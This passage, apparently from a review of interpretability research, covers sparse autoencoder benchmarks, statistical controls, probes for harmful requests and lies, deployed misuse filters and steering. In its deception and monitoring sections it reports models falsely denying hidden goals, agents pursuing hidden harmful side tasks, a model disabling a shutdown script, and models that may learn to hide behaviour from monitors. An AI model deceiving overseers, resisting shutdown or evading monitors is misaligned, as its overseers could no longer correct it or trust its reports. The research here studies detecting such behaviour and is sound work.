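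A useful score should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens and found that scores on both of the failed tests fell when the tests removed 500 latents. The spurious correlation removal score fell for two of the four SAEs even when the test removed only the usual ten.

The most direct check used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and built a perfect one by hand, with the true features as its latents. On spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the metric's ranking of the SAEs had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely they matched the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting, the correlation was −0.03.

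Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on properties that the SAEs could be expected to capture. But on the easiest of these, with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their matches to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because those evaluations require real text or a real language model.

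Even the better tests were poor at detecting the small improvements that SAE designers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes at two settings and the overall RAVEL score.

In the random-dictionary results for Gemma's middle layer, the fully trained SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder by 0.029 on probing with one latent. According to Chanin, single runs can establish a difference on that test only if it is at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs and still found no significant difference. A test with more datasets might find one, so it is safer to conclude that the two SAEs are indistinguishable on this benchmark than that they are equally good.

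### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

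*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, made from a limited sample of the network's behaviour. They would begin by stating three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation e has the smallest average error,

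L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the chosen measure of error. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs when an investigator ablates everything outside the circuit. The candidates are parts of the network, and D is the difference between the two outputs. Because researchers can ask only some of the questions on some of the inputs, they should report a margin of error. If several explanations have the same error, they should report the whole group.

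They should also compare the result with a null hypothesis, a specific account of how it could have arisen without the claimed mechanism. One worked example uses linear probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative from the activations of BERT. The same procedure is then repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as BERT) / 101.

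To get p below 0.05, BERT has to do better than at least 96 of the 100 random copies. No layer passed this test, although probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, which would normally count as evidence that the model represents sentiment throughout. Words such as "awful" predict sentiment by themselves, and random layers can preserve information about which words a review contains, so probes on the random copies can predict sentiment too.

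BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a more sensitive experiment might confirm that advantage. But the choice of comparison matters a lot here, because probe results that look impressive compared with guessing are unremarkable compared with those from random networks.

The test takes fairly little compute because twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and researchers don't have to train another language model. They can also randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, depending on which alternative explanation they want to exclude.

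A researcher could still choose the questions and candidates to favour a preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this but asks researchers to state their choices so that readers can judge them. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### What a passed control establishes

In another experiment from the same work, the probes passed the control test. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, and the controls kept the trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training the layers therefore contributed to the model's representation of location in a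 way that the embeddings and architecture could not explain.

As with any probe, the result doesn't show whether the model uses these coordinates when it answers a question about geography. It also doesn't show that coordinates are the only good description of what the layers represent, or that a probe is a better way to find out what geographic information the model contains than asking it where a city is.

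A control also rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test. Comparison with a random network could expose a "deception" latent that only responds to the word "lie", because an SAE trained on the random network may find a similar latent. But a latent that responds to lies in fiction could pass, because a network has to learn to recognise them. Ruling that out requires a different control, such as checking whether the latent activates when an honest model writes about a liar.

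## Detecting harmful requests and deception

Detection is a good test for interpretability tools because researchers can check the answers. They choose a property such as harmful intent, collect labelled examples and see which method best recognises new ones. They can train a classifier on the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a linear probe on the raw activations. They can also have a language model classify the text without access to the activations.

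Most studies of this kind report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

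### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

In March 2025, Lewis Smith (the critic of the strong feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help with a task people already cared about, detecting prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar prompts but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that predict the labels in the training data only by coincidence. If latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them should rely on the relevant concepts instead of these coincidental patterns.

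The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking text into innocuous prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets, including one of harmless requests that look toxic, and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

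A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers using a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, they were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Because the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations, the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

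Part of the problem is that an SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of this loss.

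Smith and colleagues could not decide among several further explanations and suspected a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to capture it. The dictionary may lack some of the right concepts or represent them poorly. It may also have latents for the accidental patterns, in which case limiting the number of latents would not exclude them. The team was also no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

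SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

An AUROC of 0.999 also leaves almost no room for improvement. The study shows that these SAEs did worse than a linear probe on a task the probe almost solved, but SAEs might still be useful where linear probes perform poorly.

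### Harder conditions and stronger baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for such cases in 113 datasets they assembled of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, a method called sparse probing. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

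Reporting the best test score from many SAEs can make SAEs look better than they are, because practitioners have to choose a method before seeing test scores. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on separate validation data, then measured its test score with and without SAE probes among the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test than with logistic regression.

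With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little from SAEs there, and had more hope for four difficult conditions:

| Condition | How the researchers produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
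| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

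One of the shifted datasets shows how a latent can fail when the language changes. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. They also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop, by having a language model rank the latents by relevance and removing the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by only 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant latents seem to have been too narrow.

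Several promising results disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which can catch information that appears earlier, raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The researchers then added a baseline that averages over all the tokens, with learned weights that favour the relevant ones. When both methods could choose between last-token and whole-prompt probes, SAE probes beat the baselines on 8.7% of datasets.

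A weak baseline may also explain an earlier success for SAEs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE classifiers were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. They gave both methods the whole prompt, but for the raw activations they took the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so their maxima are not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly. The Anthropic result also came from a single dataset, which might be one of the few on which SAEs do better.

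SAEs again helped to find flaws in data, but so did simpler methods. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers also ran the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and its highest-scoring examples showed that it relied on punctuation too. Another latent helped to reveal labelling mistakes in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Logistic regression identified many of the same mistakes, although the latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

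*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the researchers wanted SAEs to win, but the improvements kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. Probing scores rose slightly across eight successive SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs were also uncompetitive at detecting concepts in AxBench, a benchmark best known for comparing steering methods.

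Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a conflicting study in which SAE classifiers beat probes on Gemma models, but those probes used only the last token. They caution that differences in models, data and methods for choosing latents could also have contributed to the disagreement.

All these tasks involve properties that someone has already labelled, which suits a supervised probe. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features, if it has any, might give only a small advantage on such tasks. SAEs may be better suited to finding properties nobody has thought to label.

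### Probes for deception

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests because the label depends on what the model believes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that linear probes could pick up accidental correlations and flag honest answers as deceptive. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. Most of the variation in performance came from which pair of contrasting instructions was used to produce the training examples. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a probe for each.

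Some probes did worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after reinforcement learning, even though the training had not rewarded models for evading the probe. It cites a similar figure for models instructed to deceive. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

A truth probe can fail on deceptive answers because of the examples used to train it. If the model always answers honestly in those examples, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so the probe can learn to detect either. A probe that has learned to detect the coming answer will mistake false answers for true ones when the model lies. In one set of experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest contexts had AUROCs near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on both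 honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The second group scored this high even on a model that had learned to give false answers because training rewarded them, so the model's activations still contained the truth.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the problem with more data and larger probes. To avoid establishing intent, they looked for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, and in each one the context or common knowledge shows whether the model is saying something false. For example, an assistant might misreport the result of a tool it has just used. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The set includes honest and dishonest replies to this question after both honest and dishonest answers, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising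 that the first answer was a lie.

The probes were tested on AI agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each step, a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was inserted, and the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No" were compared. On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On the other set, BashArena, the best probe had 0.980 and the best language model 0.976.

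A larger difference appeared when the researchers set thresholds so that each detector raised false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. Of the steps after the hidden task began, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model, caught by reading the text. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. Simple linear probes usually scored close to the more elaborate ones, except when Kimi K3 was the agent, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best probes scored 0.98.

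The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, which often reveals a plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld this reasoning from the monitors because they expect it to become a less reliable guide in future models. The team also set the thresholds on the test data. On BashArena, vaguer questions produced too many false alarms, so the team asked specifically about "a hidden side task", a hint that someone monitoring a real agent might not think to give.

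Probes have a clearer advantage when the text doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models with different hidden goals about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. Once the models' reasoning was removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that saw only the text would have no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

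But detecting such lies may not require a probe. Across eight models with hidden goals, one of the best probes had a median AUROC of 0.908, while a much simpler method had 0.913. The simpler method is to ask the model whether it told the truth and compare its output probabilities for admitting and denying a lie, without using its internal activations.

One of the eight models secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. In both cases, the probe also flagged 2% of honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free-tier role. An auditor who questions a model in the wrong role could therefore miss a goal that the model has in another.

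### Probes in deployed misuse filters

AI companies already use probes to block dangerous requests, and their low cost is a major reason. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs, which added 23.7% to the cost of running it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a small text classifier, and the system averages the two scores to decide. When both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, this combination was more robust to jailbreaks than a more expensive group of text classifiers. The probe alone was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers in the new system. Google has also added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For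 Gemini* (2026).

A larger test came from the company Reflection AI in November 2026. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe reads several layers at each token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score can reflect earlier messages. The researchers divided long conversations into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each one, because a monitor should flag a harmful request but not the model's refusal of it.

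They compared the probe with three language models that read the text. The table shows the results for Kimi K3, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data:

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught in long conversations | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions wrongly flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
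| Isolated harmless requests wrongly flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |

The probe leads by a wide margin on the kind of data it was trained on. But on isolated requests from another benchmark, it caught slightly more harmful ones while raising about twice as many false alarms, and all three language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. At the rates in the table, a million ordinary coding sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms from the probe and 300 from Kimi K3. That comparison is rougher because the probe monitored every token, while the language models judged whole sessions.

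Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 16 still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The attacker had not known about the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

The probe slowed the model only slightly. With 64 users at once, it reduced output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's four GPUs and by 0.6% when it had a fifth GPU to itself.

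The 20-point lead on long conversations does not show that activations contain information missing from the text. The language models in the comparison were general-purpose and judged each chunk with a single call, following a written policy, whereas the probe had learned from about a million labelled chunks. Those labels came from a language model that read the text and used many calls to answer a series of questions about each chunk. The probe therefore learned to match judgements that a model could make from the text when given enough calls. Alfano and colleagues make the same point, and describe training as a way to transfer judgements that require many calls into a monitor that needs little compute. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer test of whether internal access improves accuracy.

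### Whether probes count as interpretability

These results can be seen as a success for interpretability if probing is considered part of the field, since large companies use probes as a safety tool. If it isn't, they look like a failure, because the field's more distinctive methods performed worse than a standard statistical technique. Barez and colleagues list probing separately from mechanistic methods but include it in the history of interpretability. In the 2010s, researchers used probes to test whether a network's activations contained information about grammar or sentence length.

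*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by DeepMind's team in December 2025, usefully distinguishes methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether they aim to explain its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability does both. A misuse probe uses the internals without explaining anything, while reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something tries to explain its behaviour without using the internals.

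On this view, the fact that linear probes beat SAE probes is evidence against decomposing activations into latents, at least for detecting known properties, but not against using the model's internals. The Anthropic and FIBS results are evidence that internal access is useful, because it reduced the compute needed for monitoring and separated lies from honest denials that looked the same.

A successful probe still explains very little about how the model recognises harm. Smith and colleagues suggest that their probe may have combined many of the model's concepts instead of finding one that stands for harmful intent. Someone who only needs to block harmful requests can ignore this. It matters more for a developer who wants to argue that a probe for lies will keep working on a more capable model, because they have test results but no explanation of why it works.

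### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

After the harmful-intent study, DeepMind's team gave research on SAEs themselves a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have justified this. They were more concerned that several groups had found SAEs disappointing on other tasks, and that the few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or artificial settings. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour.

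*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to all of the team's research. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, and now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as detecting deception. It then chooses a proxy task, something it can measure in today's models that should indicate progress on the larger problem. For deception, this might be catching a model when it lies about having faked a test. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

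The team reached this view partly by looking back at its SAE research in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what lower error would make possible. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks.

One team used the new approach to investigate Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test environment, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

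Proxy tasks can also mislead. In the team's example, a lie detector catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically, so the team advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still represents the larger problem.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, and that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Full understanding would be more likely to carry over to those systems, or at least to show when a safety method was about to fail. It would also help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour,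 such as that a model is good or that it is only pretending to be. Gao compares this to using a debugger to see what a program is doing at each step, instead of guessing from a few printed messages.

Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with values simulated from their explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use easier ones. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit that passed an easier one. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

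The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. As evidence of progress, he points out that his team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels. But the new circuits come from models that the team trained specifically to be easy to interpret.

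*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes benchmarks more directly, arguing that researchers judge interpretability methods against black-box methods that don't have the same overhead. Only the research that wins this comparison survives, even if it produces no understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related objection, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and would have been worse scientists if they had pursued only ideas likely to pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

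The complaint about benchmarks is partly right, because a linear probe learns from labels for exactly the property being tested and an SAE does not. SAEs could therefore lose at detection and still be useful for understanding. But DeepMind's team chose unfamiliar prompts because it expected SAEs to have an advantage there, and they didn't. Without the baselines, SAEs would also be compared only with other interpretability methods. The company Martian warns against this kind of "grading on a curve" in *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, its announcement of a $1 million prize for interpretability research, because a method can look good merely by beating other weak ones.

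Proxy tasks can also test how well a method explains a model. DeepMind's examples include finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving. A method that explains models well should do well on tasks like these, even if it does worse than a linear probe at sorting harmful requests from harmless ones.

The case for ambitious interpretability is stronger for models that try to avoid detection. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding would be harder to fool, because developers could find the cause of a problem and correct it. Alfano and colleagues did not test their probe against a model trying to evade it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an adversarial experiment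 in which monitors that judged one token at a time were highly vulnerable, while probes that combined information across tokens remained effective.

Another commenter doubts that full understanding is possible. To be certain of an answer about a model, an investigator would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which requires accounting for nearly all of the network's detail. Weaker arguments might be enough in practice, but even those are hard to establish because some networks compensate when an investigator removes a component.

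## Steering models and removing knowledge

Detecting a concept in a model's activations doesn't change what the model does. To change its behaviour, developers can rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the behaviour they want) or steer it by altering its activations. Interpretability researchers hoped steering would be the most precise option, because it might strengthen or weaken one concept without changing anything else. Prompting is the natural baseline for steering, because a developer who wants a model to talk about baseball can simply ask it to.

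### Computing a steering direction

Difference-in-means is the simplest way to find a steering direction. The investigator records activations on texts that express a concept and on texts that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and its activations are (3, 1) and (7, 5) on two texts about baseball and (1, 1) and (5, 5) on two texts on other subjects. The averages are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so the direction is (2, 0). Adding it to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the activation for the first baseball text. In practice, investigators rescale the direction to length 1 and multiply it by a strength they find by experiment.

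The example also shows why a direction that detects a concept well can steer badly. Projecting onto (2, 0) gives the second ordinary text a higher score than the first baseball text. A linear probe would instead learn the direction (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is 2 for both baseball texts and 0 for both ordinary texts. But adding (1, −1) to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which the probe classifies as baseball even though it matches none of the four activations. The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel variation unrelated to baseball, so steering along its direction also changes something unrelated to baseball.

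### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on detection and steering. It used two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of latents in public sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. The detection test also included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

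To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. They chose the strength using half the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

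The table shows average results for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that trains small edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains small additions to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
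| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting's lead comes from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. On the smaller model, the two methods were nearly equal. Difference-in-means scored higher than the SAEs on average but won only 58.7% of the direct comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

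The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was close to useless for steering. Using labelled examples to choose a latent greatly improved the SAE's detection score and slightly lowered its steering score. Automatic labels also put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because they often describe particular words instead of broader ideas, and a poor label gives a latent the wrong target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor performance.

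### Choosing latents for their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering on the choice of latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which doesn't show how the latent affects what the model writes. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it had little useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer promoted words for hair, although none of the words that activated it most were words for hair. Strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was "a mess".

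To find latents like the second one, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most strongly promotes. They then strengthen the latent while the model continues "In my experience," and take whichever of the 20 the model now ranks highest. The output score is approximately

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability,

so it is close to 1 if the model is almost certain to write that token. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers and rarely had a close match between the words that activated them and the words they promoted.

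On AxBench's larger model, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers when Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Prompting still scored about twice as high. The filter accounts for only part of the roughly threefold gain over the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, because the researchers' rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the scores for the other methods cover every concept.

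Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead improved the labels by matching latents to post tags on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score but remained behind prompting. Filtering by output score helped only modestly, perhaps because these latents already had better labels. Like the output filter, this procedure selects concepts that suit the SAE, so the results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a developer chooses.

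*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no method it tested improved consistently with more latents, because latents with little or negative effect eventually outweighed the useful ones. SAEs do sometimes steer better than simpler directions. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), SAE steering was better than difference-in-means at making models reason step by step, and its benefits transferred better to a second set of problems.

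### Whether prompting keeps its lead

A jailbreak can get around a developer's prompt telling a model never to discuss a subject, a weakness of prompting that AxBench didn't test. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions that strengthen or remove a direction in the model's activations. They used pairs of responses, one with a concept and one without. Training aimed to make the response with the concept more likely when the direction was strengthened and the other more likely when it was removed. To remove a direction, they subtracted the activation's component along it whenever that component was positive. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

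On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this training substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting for adding a concept. For suppressing a concept, the interventions withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompts. This is a good reason to use steering as a safeguard in a model the developer runs. Steering wouldn't stop someone who has the model's weights, who can run the model without the intervention. The result is evidence for trained interventions in general, not for SAEs.

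Steering can also beat prompting on an ordinary task. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can answer 70 questions in a chosen language, for 32 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means averaged 84.5 out of 100 on a score that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer, compared with about 67 for prompting and 42.3 for an SAE version of difference-in-means. But prompting did much better in several languages with less training data, including Maltese, where it scored 68.7 and difference-in-means scored 15.6. The comparison may understate prompting, because the prompt only added a short phrase such as "Respond in German", whereas each steering method used the best settings found for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the SAE version and plain difference-in-means were applied at different layers, so the gap between them may not come entirely from the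 SAE.

Prompting mostly outperformed internal methods in *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a broader benchmark that tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to meet a requirement such as writing in lowercase, using one sentence or ending with "Hope this helps!". Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% for the best internal method for each model. No internal method ever produced the required ending.

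The best internal methods did slightly better than prompting when an agent had to use software tools over several turns, but the differences were only 6, 14 and 1 of the 600 conversations for the three models. These differences are also weak evidence because each is between one prompt and the highest-scoring of several internal methods.

Side effects were sometimes severe. When the aim was to shorten Llama's mathematical reasoning, prompting cut its length by 29.6% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. Steering along a linear probe's direction cut the length by only 22.8% but lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

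### A replication with coffee and coffins

Averages across hundreds of concepts don't show how an individual latent behaves. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known results from Claude 3 Sonnet, including latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and other recognisable concepts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers.

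The basic results held up. A coffee latent in layer 18 was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". With this latent suppressed, the model responded to a sentence about a funeral by writing "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering therefore worked even though the label was wrong. A developer who relied on the label to remove references to coffee would have changed how the model wrote about funerals.

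They also found that the results depended on several choices:

- **Layer:** Steering worked best in the middle layers. It often produced chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones.
- **Strength:** With a tennis latent at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It became tennis only at strength 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8.
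- **Context:** A latent with a label about wine and coffee was inactive on "coffee" alone but active in "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison".

The finding about late layers seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found there. The studies used different models and set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues scaled it to the largest latent activation on the prompt. If activations grow in later layers, a fixed strength becomes a smaller relative change, which could explain some of the disagreement.

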